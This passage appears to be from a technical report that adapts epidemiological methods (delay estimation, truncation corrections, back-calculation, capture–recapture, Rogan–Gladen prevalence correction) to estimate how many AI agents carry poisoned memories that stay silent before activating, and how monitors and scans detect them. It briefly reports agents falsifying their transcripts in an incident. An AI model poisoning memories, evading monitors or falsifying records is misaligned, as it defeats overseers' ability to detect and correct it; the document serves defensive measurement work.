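| g(c) | Probability density of the corruption date c between c₁ and c₂ |
| f(t) | Probability density of a silent period of t days |
| F(t) | Probability that a silent period lasts at most t days |
| D | Last date on which an activation could enter the data |

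For one case, the likelihood is

L = ∫ ∫ g(c) f(s − c) ds dc

where c runs from c₁ to c₂ and s from s₁ to s₂. The formula goes through every possible pair of dates and adds up their probabilities. Since f is zero for negative values, pairs in which activation comes before corruption contribute nothing.

Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, advise against skipping the integral and assuming that corruption happened halfway between the two copies. With copies 30 days apart and r = 0.1, the new carriers in the later copy became corrupted 8.4 days before it on average. Using the midpoint of 15 days would therefore add almost a week to the typical silent period.

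The choice of g can matter more than the choice of f. *The latency time of SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant* (Arntzen, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,951 people from an outbreak in Ho Chi Minh City that was growing at a rate of 0.106 a day, close to the rate in the fleet example. It estimated the time from infection to infectiousness when both dates were uncertain. Assuming that the risk of infection grew with the outbreak gave a mean of 3.2 days. Assuming a constant risk gave much larger values, whereas switching between three families of curve for the delay made almost no difference.

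A growing risk isn't always the right assumption, though. If the agent could only have picked up the false memory from one shared file that didn't change, each day it read the file may be about equally likely to be the day it picked up the memory. The lab should then base g on the dates the agent read the file, not on the growth of the whole fleet.

### Correcting for activations still to come

Right truncation adds a denominator to the likelihood. A case enters the data only if it activates by date D, so its probability has to be divided by the chance of that happening:

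L = [∫ ∫ g(c) f(s − c) ds dc] / [∫ g(c) F(D − c) dc]

In the denominator, c again runs from c₁ to c₂. If the mean silent period is 30 days, an agent corrupted 10 days before D has a 28% chance of appearing in the data, compared with 86% for one corrupted 60 days before D.

Suppose that a memory was clean on day 0 and corrupt on day 10, the first activation came between days 24 and 25, and the data end on day 40. If g grows at 10% a day and silent periods are exponentially distributed, the uncorrected probability of this record is 1.8% for a mean silent period of 30 days and 1.2% for a mean of 7.5 days. The correction raises the 30-day probability to 2.6% and barely changes the 7.5-day one. One case can't determine the mean, but applying the correction across thousands of cases moves the best estimate from 7.5 days towards 30.

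The correction doesn't require assuming a shape for the curve. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describe a version that amounts to running the Kaplan–Meier estimator backwards in time. The invented data below show how it works.

| Became a carrier | Activated in the same week | One week later | Two weeks later |
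|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks ago | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Last week | 20 | 12 | Not yet possible |
| This week | 50 | Not yet possible | Not yet possible |

Of the 102 detected cases, 80 (78%) activated in the week of corruption. But only the oldest group has had time to show a two-week delay, and 4 of its 20 cases (20%) did. The two oldest groups have both had time to show a one-week delay. Of their 48 cases with a delay of at most one week, 18 (37.5%) waited the full week. The share that activated in the same week is therefore (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.375) = 50%, rather than 78%.

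All of these percentages depend on the 20 cases in the oldest group. When that group is very small, Seaman and colleagues recommend using a shorter maximum delay, which makes the estimate more stable but means it doesn't cover longer delays.

Corrections of this kind have changed real estimates considerably. Using early COVID-19 data, Linton, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020, *Incubation Period and Other Epidemiological Characteristics of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Infections*) estimated a mean time from first symptoms to hospital admission of 3.9 days without the correction and 9.7 days with it, though the plausible range for the corrected figure was 5.4 to 17 days. Their estimate of the mean incubation period hardly changed, rising from 5.0 to 5.6 days. Charniga and colleagues cite another analysis in which the correction raised the mean incubation period from 3.5 to 4.7 days and the quarantine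 needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 to 14 days.

### One correction, not two

When silent periods are exponential and growth is steady, a lab can undo the growth bias by hand. It takes the average of 7.5 days and solves for the true mean:

1/(1/7.5 − 0.1) = 30 days

This is an alternative to the truncation correction. Both make up for the same missing cases, and Charniga and colleagues warn that applying both makes the estimate too long. Here, putting the corrected 30 days through the formula again would give an absurd result of minus 15 days.

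They recommend the truncation correction where possible because it doesn't require the lab to know the growth rate throughout the outbreak. A small error in that rate can change the estimate a lot. If true growth were 11% a day and the lab used 10%, an observed average of 7.5 days would give an estimate of 30 days instead of the correct 43.

The estimate is imprecise even with the right growth rate. The average of 100 cases with exact dates would typically fall between about 6 and 9 days, which corresponds to a true mean of 15 to 90 days. A thousand cases would narrow the range for the true mean to roughly 24 to 39 days. The truncation correction is usually even less precise, because it ignores how many agents became carriers on each date.

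Standard software may also perform poorly on a fleet like this one. According to Charniga and colleagues, the method they recommend performs less well when growth is very fast and delays are long, because it treats every date in the corruption window as equally likely. That assumption is a poor approximation when copies are a month apart and carriers double every week. More frequent copies would largely solve the problem.

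### Long silences and carriers that never activate

No correction can recover silent periods longer than the time covered by the data. Seaman and colleagues show that if some delays exceed that time, detected cases determine the distribution only up to an unknown constant. A lab with 60 days of data can estimate the distribution of silent periods lasting up to 60 days, but not what share last longer. Fitting a curve will produce an estimate for the longer periods, but that estimate comes from the lab's choice of curve.

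For example, the three distributions tabulated earlier, which differ in how much activation rates vary between agents, have true means of 30 days, 60 days and infinity. In a compromise growing by 10% a day, the silent periods of detected cases would average 7.5, 7.1 and 6.8 days, so the longest true mean produces the shortest average. Telling those averages apart would take at least several hundred cases, even with exact dates.

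Carriers that never activate are invisible for the same reason. Statisticians deal with them using a cure model, named after patients whose disease never returns. If p is the share of carriers that ever activate and F(t) describes the silent periods of those that do, the share still silent after t days is

1 − p × F(t)

If only a share p of carriers ever activate, the share still silent levels off at 1 − p instead of falling to zero. But p cancels out of the likelihood for detected cases, just as the share of infected people who ever show symptoms cancels out of the formula from Park and colleagues. Suppose 100 agents a day become carriers in one fleet and all of them eventually activate, while 1,000 a day become carriers in another and only a tenth ever activate. If the silent periods of those that activate are the same, the two fleets produce identical records of detected cases.

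Memories that wear off cause a similar problem. In the earlier example where half of corrupted memories lost their effect before activating, the rest activated after 15 days on average. In the growing fleet, those detected cases would average six days. A lab that corrected perfectly for growth would get 15 days, which is right for the memories that activated but does not describe the other half.

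To estimate p, a lab has to follow carriers that have not activated. It could copy them into a contained test environment, give them ordinary work and record the share still silent after each month. If that share stayed at 40% from the third month to the twelfth, it would suggest that about 40% never activate under those conditions. If it kept falling slowly, the lab would need a longer test to distinguish a permanently silent group from a very slow one.

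### Adding carriers found by a scan

A scan can find carriers before they activate. If an agent became a carrier 20 days before the scan and was still silent when scanned, its silent period is at least 20 days. Such cases are right-censored, like the unfinished chains in the file-sharing study. Leaving them out because they have no activation date brings back the original bias.

A scan of the whole fleet makes the silent period much easier to estimate. Suppose 1,000 agents in the growing fleet have ever been corrupted. About 250 of them have activated, after 7.5 days on average, and the other 750 have been silent for an average of 7.5 days so far. Together they have spent 1,000 × 7.5 = 7,500 days in silence. Dividing by the 250 first activations gives 30 days, which is the true mean.

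With a complete scan, the truncation correction is unnecessary. Each activated case contributes the probability of its delay, and each silent carrier contributes the probability of staying silent for at least as long as it has. Unlike detected cases alone, these data contain some information about p, although only for the period they cover.

The calculation depends on the scan finding every silent carrier. If the scan's sensitivity is 50%, it finds 375 of the 750, the total falls to about 4,700 days, and the estimate drops to 19 days. A lab that knows its scan has this sensitivity can count each silent carrier found twice, provided the scan is equally likely to miss old and new corruption.

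The results are different when a lab's only data come from surveying silent carriers on one day and following them to activation. Carriers that stay silent longer are more likely to be present that day, so the survey overrepresents them. In a stable fleet with a mean silent period of 30 days, the silent carriers present on a given day will have silent periods of 60 days on average. In the earlier example of busy and quiet agents, half of new carriers are quiet, but about 95% of the silent carriers found in a survey of a stable fleet would be quiet.

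Early estimates of the incubation period of COVID-19 contained a version of this error. They used travellers who fell ill after leaving Wuhan, which excluded anyone whose incubation period was short enough that they fell ill before leaving. Statisticians call this exclusion left truncation. In simulations in *Two biases in incubation time estimation related to exposure* (Arntzen, Fiocco and Geskus, 2024), ignoring it made the estimated median incubation period several days too long.

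The correction is to divide each case's likelihood by the chance that the carrier was still silent on the survey date v:

∫ g(c) [1 − F(v − c)] dc

This applies to a lab that starts with a survey and waits, but not to the complete dataset above, which also includes carriers that activated before the scan.

### Logs that don't go back far enough

A lab can't date a corruption that happened before its oldest log. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a series of conventional network intrusions. The intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average, and in many cases the records of how they first got in no longer existed.

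Suppose a lab keeps logs for 90 days and drops any case it can't date. While the compromise is growing by 10% a day, this hardly matters, because almost no detected case has been silent for that long. Once the number of new carriers is falling by 2% a day, about 30% of activations come from memories more than 90 days old. Dropping those cases would reduce the average recorded silent period from 75 days to 36. A retention period that was long enough during the growth phase can therefore become the main source of error later.

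Using the oldest surviving log as the corruption date also makes the silent periods in these cases look too short. It's better to keep the cases and give each a wide window for the corruption date, starting at the earliest possible date, such as the day the agent was created or the day a poisoned skill became available. Arntzen, Nguyen Duc and colleagues did this in the Vietnamese data, setting missing start dates to the known beginning of the outbreak.

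Keeping only the cases with precise dates can itself bias the estimate. People remember recent exposures better than old ones, so cases with short incubation periods tend to have more precise dates. In simulations by Arntzen, Fiocco and Geskus, restricting the analysis to cases with narrow exposure windows made the estimated incubation period too short, while using all cases did not. A lab that keeps daily copies of memory for a month and monthly copies after that would have the same pattern in its records, because it could date recent compromises more precisely than old ones.

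Memory systems that rewrite their notes can make the silent period look shorter than it was. If the system merges a false entry into a new summary on day 25 and the agent acts on it on day 30, the lab may estimate a silent period of five days from the entry's timestamp. The lab needs to trace the entry back through its earlier versions to find the original date.

### What a lab needs to record

The model needs one row per carrier, including carriers that have never activated.

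| Field | Use in the model |
|---|---|
| Date the memory store was created | Earliest possible corruption date |
| Last clean copy and first corrupted copy | c₁ and c₂ |
| Source of the false entry, with links to earlier versions | Finds the original date and helps to choose g |
| Last session known to be harmless and first session known to have acted on the entry | s₁ and s₂ |
| How the lab found the case | Decides between truncation and censoring |
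| Date of cleaning, deletion or retirement | End of observation for a carrier that never activated |
| Conversations per day | Measures silence in conversations as well as days |
| Model, memory system and version | Allows separate estimates for different products |
| Oldest available log and closing date of the data | Identifies incomplete windows and sets D |

An activation must come after the corruption that caused it, so if the agent activates between two copies of its memory, the activation date replaces the later copy's date as c₂.

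A lab can easily forget to record how it found each case. If it finds 50 carriers through misbehaviour and 50 through a scan, but records all 100 only as "detected", analysts can't later apply the right formula to each. The lab should also keep the record somewhere the agents can't edit.

The closing date, D, should also allow for the time it takes to investigate a suspicious session. If that takes a week, most of the past week's activations are missing from the data, and D should be a week before the day the lab runs the analysis. Arntzen, Nguyen Duc and colleagues handled a three-day reporting delay this way, leaving out positive tests from the last few days.

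Charniga and colleagues recommend reporting the estimate with and without the truncation correction, along with the spread of the distribution and the course of the outbreak. For the silent period, the 95th percentile would often be more useful than the mean, because it affects how long a lab has to keep watching. It is also the part of the distribution that is estimated least accurately from short datasets.

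### Dwell times published by security firms

Security firms have published a similar figure, dwell time, for conventional intrusions for years. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) defines it as the number of days an attacker is present in a system before detection. The worldwide median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026), up from 11 in 2024 and 10 in 2023 (Mandiant, 2025).

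Mandiant's 14-day dwell time is a poor estimate of how long a corrupted memory stays silent. Dwell time can continue after a silent period would have ended, since an intruder may be stealing data from the first hour. The figure also covers only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so it excludes those that nobody has detected.

When the number of intrusions is growing, published medians understate dwell times, and the error is greater for longer dwell times. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs under false pretences. If intrusions of every kind doubled each year and dwell times were exponentially distributed, a reported median of 14 days would correspond to a true median of about 14.6 days, but a reported median of 122 days would correspond to about 183. The bias is therefore largest for the intrusions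 that most resemble a compromised memory that stays silent for a long time.

Dwell time can also end because the attacker reveals the intrusion, rather than because the victim's monitoring detects it. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually because the attacker wanted to be paid. A short dwell time in those cases is not evidence of good detection.

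The start date is often uncertain as well. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that the usual 90 days of logs can't show how an intrusion lasting nearly 400 days began, and recommends keeping logs for much longer. If investigators date such an intrusion from the earliest surviving evidence, they get only a minimum estimate of the silent period.

Mandiant gives two explanations for the rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days. Kutscher attributes it to attackers' growing skill at avoiding detection, while the report cites the number of espionage and North Korean worker cases. The changing mix of cases could account for much of the rise, even if no kind of intrusion became harder to detect. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups went from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed. If espionage cases had a median of 122 days in both years and all others had a median of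 10, that change alone would raise the overall median from about 11 to 12.6 days, roughly half of the reported increase. This is only a rough check because it assumes exponential dwell times and that each group's share of attackers equals its share of cases.

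## How many undetected cases lie behind the detected ones?

When US health officials met in 1986 to estimate the size of the AIDS epidemic, doctors had reported 21,000 cases. *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* (Karon and Dondero, 1990) gives a later estimate by the Centers for Disease Control that about 750,000 Americans were carrying HIV at the start of that year, roughly 36 for every reported case. Most of them had no symptoms yet, because without treatment AIDS typically develops about ten years after infection. A lab that finds corrupted memories only when agents misbehave similarly misses those that haven't yet affected behavior, though the delay is shorter.

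### Working backwards from detected cases

The statisticians Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail developed back-calculation for HIV in the 1980s. The method uses the number of people who fall ill in each period, and how long the disease takes to appear, to estimate how many earlier infections would have produced those cases. Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence*, say that back-calculation still plays a key role in monitoring HIV and other slow diseases.

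If I(s) is the number of new infections at time s and f is the probability density of the delay, the number of new cases at time t is

A(t) = ∫ I(s) f(t − s) ds

where s runs from the start of the outbreak to t. This kind of sum is a convolution, and it spreads each day's infections over the days that follow. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, also give a version for separate periods such as weeks:

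Aᵢ = I₁fᵢ₋₁ + I₂fᵢ₋₂ + … + Iᵢf₀

For agents, I is the number of new carriers and A is the number of first activations. We assume for now that the lab detects every carrier at its first activation.

The invented dataset used earlier to correct for right truncation also illustrates the reversal. In it, 50% of carriers activated in the week they were corrupted, 30% one week later and 20% two weeks later. Suppose the lab knows these percentages but not when any particular agent became a carrier. It has detected 10, 26 and 66 cases in the first three weeks of the outbreak.

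| Week | Detected | Due to carriers from earlier weeks | Remainder | New carriers (remainder ÷ 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 66 | 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 16 | 50 | 100 |

The lab has detected 102 cases, but 160 agents have become carriers, so 58 are still undetected. Fifty of those 58 became carriers in the past week.

### A multiplier for steady growth

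When a compromise grows at a steady rate, a lab can estimate the hidden carriers without a table. If every silent carrier has the same chance of activating each day, then

daily detections = silent carriers / mean silent period

The total number of detected cases also grows at the rate r, so

daily detections = r × cases detected so far

Setting the two equal gives r × mean silent period silent carriers for each detected case. Adding the detected case itself gives

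carriers ever corrupted / cases detected = 1 + r × mean silent period

In the fleet example, r is 0.1 per day and the mean is 30 days, so the ratio is 4. A lab with 1,000 detected cases would have about 3,000 silent carriers. Even if it stopped all new corruption that day, it should expect those carriers to activate, half of them within three weeks.

The ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of the silent period. A lab that used the uncorrected average of 7.5 days would get a ratio of 1.75 and expect 750 silent carriers instead of 3,000.

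If half of all carriers never activate, the true ratio doubles to 8. Besides the 1,000 detected cases, there would then be 3,000 carriers that will activate later and 4,000 that never will. A lab can't learn this from the detected cases, for the reason Seaman and colleagues gave for delays longer than the data cover. If it used the 7.5-day average and also missed the half that never activates, it would estimate a total of 1,750 carriers when the true figure was 8,000.

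Detection may also lag activation, as when the accountant took 15 days to notice the misdirected invoices. If that delay averages 15 days and also follows an exponential curve, it multiplies the ratio by another 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5. There would then be ten carriers for each detected one, even if every carrier eventually activates.

The formula is exact only for exponential delays. For a silent period T with any distribution, the ratio is 1 divided by the average of e^(−rT). The table gives this ratio for the distributions discussed earlier.

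| Silent periods | Mean | 1 + r × mean | Exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every day | 30 days | 4 | 4 |
| Gamma, standard deviation 15 days | 30 days | 4 | 9.4 |
| Always 30 days | 30 days | 4 | 20 |
| Activation rates vary between agents, k = 2 | 60 days | 7 | 4.4 |
| Activation rates vary more, k = 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 4.7 |

In the last row, the ratio is less than 5 even though the mean silent period is infinite, because most carriers in a fast-growing compromise are recent. The ratio therefore depends mainly on how many activate within the first few weeks. Very slow carriers make little difference until growth stops, when they become most of those left.

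When a compromise is steady, no fixed multiplier converts detected cases into hidden ones, because the detected total keeps rising while the hidden number stays the same. *A New Method for Estimating the Number of Undiagnosed HIV Infected*, a study of men in the Seattle area, handles this situation with the steady-state identity given earlier, taking the mean time to diagnosis as the duration.

### Recent corruption hardly shows

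Detected cases contain very little information about the most recent infections. *Estimating the effective reproduction number of HIV infections in Japan* (Fujiwara and Nishiura, 2026) uses an incubation-period distribution in which only about 1% of untreated people develop AIDS within two years. Infections could therefore double in a year without visibly changing that year's AIDS cases. Carlin and Gelman made this point in a published comment on work by Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell, and were puzzled that it reported so little uncertainty for recent years.

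How badly this affects agents depends on how soon some of them activate. Suppose a fleet has had 100 new carriers and 100 activations a day for months, and the daily number of new carriers doubled a week ago. If silent periods are exponential with a mean of 30 days, today's activations will have risen to about 121. A lab might notice that, although chance alone moves the daily count by about 10. If silent periods still average 30 days but have a standard deviation of 15 days, the doubling adds fewer than two activations a day, which is too few to notice against that chance variation.

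The Japanese data illustrate this uncertainty. Fujiwara and Nishiura used HIV and AIDS diagnoses up to the end of 2025 to estimate the reproduction number R for each year. Their main estimate for 2025 was 0.85, with a 95% range of 0.22 to 2.01, so the epidemic could have been shrinking fast or doubling with each generation. Without the 2025 data, the latest estimate was above 1, but adding that year's diagnoses brought it back down. They attribute such movements at the end of the series to uncertainty rather than real changes in transmission.

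### Why the reversal needs smoothing

Back-calculation can turn small errors in the counts into large errors in the estimates. This isn't a problem in the three-week table, because half of all carriers activate immediately. Suppose instead that 10% activate in the week of their corruption, 30% a week later and 60% two weeks later. One extra detection in the first week would then change the estimated numbers of new carriers in the first five weeks by +10, −30, +30, +90 and −450.

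The fleet example has a milder form of the same problem. With exponential silent periods and a mean of 30 days, the reversal simplifies to

new carriers today = activations today + 30 × daily change in activations

With 1,000 silent carriers, about 33 activate today and the daily number is rising by about 3.3, which gives 133 new carriers. But chance alone typically changes the difference between two days' counts by about 8, and multiplying that by 30 gives an error of nearly 250, so many of the daily estimates would be negative.

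Statisticians therefore assume that the number of new infections changes gradually. They may hold it constant over blocks of several years, or fit a spline (a flexible curve made of joined pieces) and penalise sharp bends. Smoothing makes the past much clearer, but for the most recent period it mostly replaces missing data with an assumption. The published discussion of Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell's work shows that the latest estimated infection rates continue an exponential curve, a straight line or a flat line, depending on the method.

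Fujiwara and Nishiura compared two of these choices, splines and constant blocks. The 95% range for the latest R was 1.79 wide with splines and 0.39 wide with blocks. Each year's original estimate was also closer to the later one, made with more data, when they used blocks, with a typical error of 0.17 compared with 0.52 for splines. But this test measures how little the estimates change, so a method can do well on it and still be wrong. The blocks had also put the latest R above 1 in 2021 and 2024.

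Smoothing does not correct a wrong delay distribution. Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell (1992), in *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation*, tried incubation periods estimated from three groups of patients. The three estimates fitted the reported AIDS cases equally well but gave very different infection curves. For leprosy, which can also take years to appear, *Back-calculating the incidence of infection of leprosy in a Bayesian framework* explains that one set of case counts can't determine both the number of infections and the delay.

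If a fleet of agents has 100 activations today and the number is growing by 10% a day, a mean silent period of 7.5 days implies 175 new carriers today, while a mean of 30 days implies 400. Both means reproduce the activation counts perfectly, so the mean has to be estimated from other evidence, such as cases with known corruption dates.

Even with these weaknesses, back-calculation got the size of the American HIV epidemic roughly right. According to Karon and Dondero, the estimates presented around the 1989 CDC workshop ranged from 650,000 to 1.4 million infected people. Blood surveys, which rely on different assumptions, gave a range of 800,000 to 1.2 million. The CDC settled on about one million.

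### When better monitoring looks like an outbreak

An increase in detected cases may mean that more agents are becoming carriers, or only that the lab is finding them sooner. Birrell, Gill and colleagues (2013), in *HIV incidence in men who have sex with men*, had to separate these explanations for HIV diagnoses in England and Wales. Between 2001 and 2010, annual diagnoses rose by more than half, from 1,640 to 2,550, while the number of HIV tests at sexual health clinics rose 3.7-fold.

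There was no clear change in the estimated number of new infections, which was about 2,300–2,500 a year at the end of the decade. The mean time to diagnosis fell from 4.0 to 3.2 years. The estimated number of undiagnosed men was 7,370 in 2001 and 7,690 in 2010. The 2010 estimate was much less certain, with a range of 5,460 to 10,580, because many recent infections had not yet been diagnosed.

A lab could misread an upgrade to its own monitoring in the same way. Suppose that 100 agents become carriers each day and detection takes 60 days on average, so the fleet has a stable 6,000 undetected carriers. If a better monitor cuts the average to 30 days, detections jump from 100 to 200 a day, then gradually fall back to 100 as the monitor clears half of the backlog.

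If the lab kept using the old 60-day delay, back-calculation would wrongly show about 6,000 agents becoming carriers on the day of the upgrade and almost none right after. The lab should therefore record when it changes a monitor and use a separate delay distribution for each version.

Delays can also change when the agents themselves change. The rise in American AIDS cases slowed in 1987. Karon and Dondero discuss several possible reasons: fewer infections years earlier, less complete reporting, or new treatments such as zidovudine that delayed the disease. According to one model, treating 5,000 to 7,000 men could have been enough to explain the slowdown. Similarly, if a lab switched its fleet to a model that acted on corrupted memories half as often, activations would halve at once even though no carriers had been removed.

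### Dating each compromise

HIV researchers improved their estimates by using CD4 counts to gauge roughly how long each newly diagnosed person had been infected. The CD4 count measures certain immune cells in the blood that HIV slowly destroys, so a low count suggests an old infection. Birrell and colleagues used counts taken around the time of diagnosis and described them as fundamental to reliable estimates. The share of men diagnosed with a count of at least 350 rose from 48% to 65%, which is consistent with earlier diagnosis.

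Another marker comes from antibody tests that distinguish recent infections from older ones. Kirwan, Presanis and colleagues, in *Adjusting for seroconversion and migration in the CD4 back-calculation method*, added this marker to a CD4 model for gay and bisexual men in the United Kingdom. It was available for 59% of diagnoses between 2011 and 2019. Adding it changed the estimate of new infections in 2019 from 1,020 (range 540 to 1,790) to 960 (range 630 to 1,570). The range narrowed by about a quarter, which is useful but leaves a lot of uncertainty. The estimated number of undiagnosed men also fell, moving closer to estimates from other methods.

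For an agent, the obvious marker is the time the memory system saved the false entry. This can be accurate to the second, whereas a CD4 count dates an infection only roughly because people lose these cells at different rates. A lab with reliable timestamps could use a method Sun and colleagues describe for CD4 data. It weights each detected case by 1/P(x), where x is the time since infection and P(x) is the chance of detection within that time.

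In the fleet example, an agent corrupted 60 days ago has an 86% chance of having activated by now, so each detected case of that age represents about 1.2 carriers. A case corrupted ten days ago represents 3.5, and one corrupted yesterday represents about 30. Adding up these weights by corruption date gives the number of new carriers on each day without reversing a convolution. The estimates for recent days are very uncertain, though, because one more or one fewer detected case corrupted yesterday changes that day's estimate by about 30.

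With these weights, wrong timestamps can greatly distort the estimate. If the memory system rewrote a 60-day-old false entry yesterday and gave it a new date, the lab would count it as 30 carriers instead of 1.2. A software update that redated every entry in the fleet would look like a mass compromise. HIV models can err in the opposite direction, because CD4 counts sometimes dip briefly soon after infection and make a new infection look old.

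Saved versions of the memory protect against this by limiting the true date to a known range. A previous negative HIV test gives similar information. *An Enhanced Cross-Sectional HIV Incidence Estimator that Incorporates Prior HIV Test Results* (2023) combines earlier test results with the antibody marker to identify recent infections more accurately than the marker alone.

Some agents may already be carriers when they enter the fleet, for example because a user imported memories from another service. Their false entries have real dates, but counting them as new corruptions within the fleet would overstate how fast the compromise is spreading there. Kirwan and colleagues describe a similar problem with migration, which the standard HIV model leaves out.

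Timestamps don't reveal carriers that never activate. To count them, a lab needs a detection method that doesn't depend on their behaviour.

### Comparing two lists of carriers

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish or other animals in a population. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish. The method needs neither a delay distribution nor a growth rate.

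A lab could do the same with two independent ways of finding carriers, such as a monitor that watches what agents do and a scan that reads what they have stored. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ carriers and m appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the monitor finds 400 carriers, the scan finds 300, and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000. The lab has found 640 different carriers, so about 1,360 remain hidden.

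This works only if the overlap is reasonably large. With 100 carriers on each list and five on both, the estimate is also 2,000, but with three on both it is about 3,300.

Bias is a more serious problem, because the two methods may find the same easy cases. Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 carriers have an obvious false memory that each method finds half of the time, and the other 1,000 have a subtle one that each finds 10% of the time. Each list would contain 600 carriers, with 260 on both, so the estimated total would be 1,385. The lab would have found 940 carriers and would conclude that about 445 were hidden, when 1,060 were.

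This kind of overlap seems likely for agents. In the MemoryDojo experiments, the system sometimes saved new copies of the false instruction, so an agent that had acted on it might also contain more corrupted text for a scan to find. Two monitors built on the same language model would probably also miss some of the same cases.

The estimate is still correct if only one of the methods is equally likely to find every carrier. Suppose that half of the 2,000 carriers never activate, the monitor finds 400 of the other half, and a scan of randomly chosen agents finds 400 of all 2,000. Since the scan finds a fifth of all carriers, it would find about 80 of the monitor's 400. The estimate would then be 400 × 400 / 80 = 2,000, which includes the carriers that never activate. The lab doesn't need to know how many carriers the scan misses, as long as the scan is equally likely to miss those that have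 activated and those that haven't.

Cleaning can make the estimate too high. If the lab removes a false memory as soon as the monitor finds it, a later scan will miss that agent, and the overlap between the two lists will be too small. The lab can avoid this by scanning copies of the memory saved before the cleaning. It also has to recognise when the same agent appears on both lists, because missing half of the matches doubles the estimated total.

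Security researchers faced the identity problem when they tried to measure botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals control remotely. In 2009, a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over the Torpig botnet for ten days. They saw about 1.2 million internet addresses, but the infected machines also sent unique identifiers, which showed that there were only about 180,000 machines. Many home computers had changed address during the ten days, so counting addresses overstated the botnet's size almost sevenfold. Counting addresses can also understate the size, because infected computers in the same office may share one address.

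Estimates for the Storm botnet varied much more. In 2007, published figures ranged from one million to 50 million computers. Soon afterwards, researchers joined its network and counted between about 5,000 and 40,000 active machines online at a time. The published figures were meant to cover every infected computer, including those offline, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 25-fold.

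An agent may similarly get a new session identifier each time it starts. If two detection methods recorded different sessions of the same agent, the lab would miss the match and its estimate would be too high. The lists should therefore identify carriers by something that stays the same between sessions, such as the agent's account together with its memory store.

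## What do samples of conversations and of stored memories reveal?

A lab can rarely check every conversation or stored memory, so it has to use samples. A sample of conversations reveals compromises that have activated, and a sample of stored memories can also reveal those that have not activated yet. When few agents carry a compromise, the two kinds of sample give very different results.

### Reading 1% of conversations

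On the day the fleet has 1,000 carriers (a prevalence of 0.1%), about 33 of its ten million conversations contain an activation. A random 1% sample, or 100,000 conversations, would contain a third of an activation on average. At that rate, a monitor with 90% sensitivity would catch about one activation every three or four days. If its specificity is 99.9%, it would also raise about 100 false alarms a day, so someone would have to investigate more than 300 alarms to find one real activation.

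A monitor that reads more conversations catches more activations, but its ratio of real to false alarms stays the same. If it read all ten million, it would catch 30 activations and raise 10,000 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than three conversations per million.

If the number of carriers held steady, a month of sampling would catch about nine activations, and that count would typically vary by a third through chance. In the growing fleet, the number of carriers rises 17-fold over the same month, so the monthly average would poorly estimate the number at the end.

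A random sample of conversations also overrepresents busy agents. In the earlier example, 95% of sampled conversations come from the busy half, but most carriers that stay silent for a long time are in the quiet half. Sampling also depends on accurate transcripts, and agents falsified some of theirs in the July incident.

A monitor can find much more in the same sample by looking for something that happens more often than activation. The table shows this for the fleet with 1,000 carriers, assuming the monitor misses nothing.

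| What the monitor looks for | Conversations per day | In a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on the corrupted memory | 33 | 0.3 |
| The agent stores it and becomes a carrier | 100 | 1 |
| The system retrieves it, including in 5% of unrelated conversations | 540 | 5 |
| The system loads it every time | 10,000 | 100 |

The 5% is within the 3–8% that Pulipaka and colleagues measured for unrelated requests for advice. If a product loads the whole memory for every conversation and logs what it loaded, a sample of conversations is also a sample of memories, although it still overrepresents busy agents.

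A lab could also choose suspicious conversations instead of random ones. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth checking for safety. Suppose a similar method ranks the fleet's conversations by risk, and the riskiest 1% contain half of all activations. If the lab reads 50,000 of those and 50,000 of the rest, it catches about 7.6 activations a day, compared with 0.3 with random sampling.

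Such a selection has a much higher share of bad conversations than the fleet, so the lab has to weight its findings. It read half of the risky conversations and one in 198 of the others, so each activation it found counts as two in the first group and 198 in the second. The lab will find an activation in the second group only about every two weeks, and the estimated total will jump each time. Targeted reading is therefore good for finding cases but does little to show how many there are among ordinary-looking conversations.

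### Scanning 10,000 memories

Suppose the lab instead scans 10,000 randomly chosen memory stores, one per agent, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Ten of the stores belong to carriers, and the scan flags nine of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean stores. If the lab counted all 109 flagged stores as compromised, it would estimate a prevalence of 1.09%, almost 11 times the true figure of 0.1%.

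Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Let p be the true prevalence, p\* the share of stores that the scan flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged stores are the carriers that the scan catches plus the clean agents that it wrongly flags:

p\* = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (p\* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

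In the example, this is (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, the right answer. But the number of flagged stores varies by chance. With n stores scanned, the standard error is

√(p\*(1 − p\*)/n) / (Se + Sp − 1)

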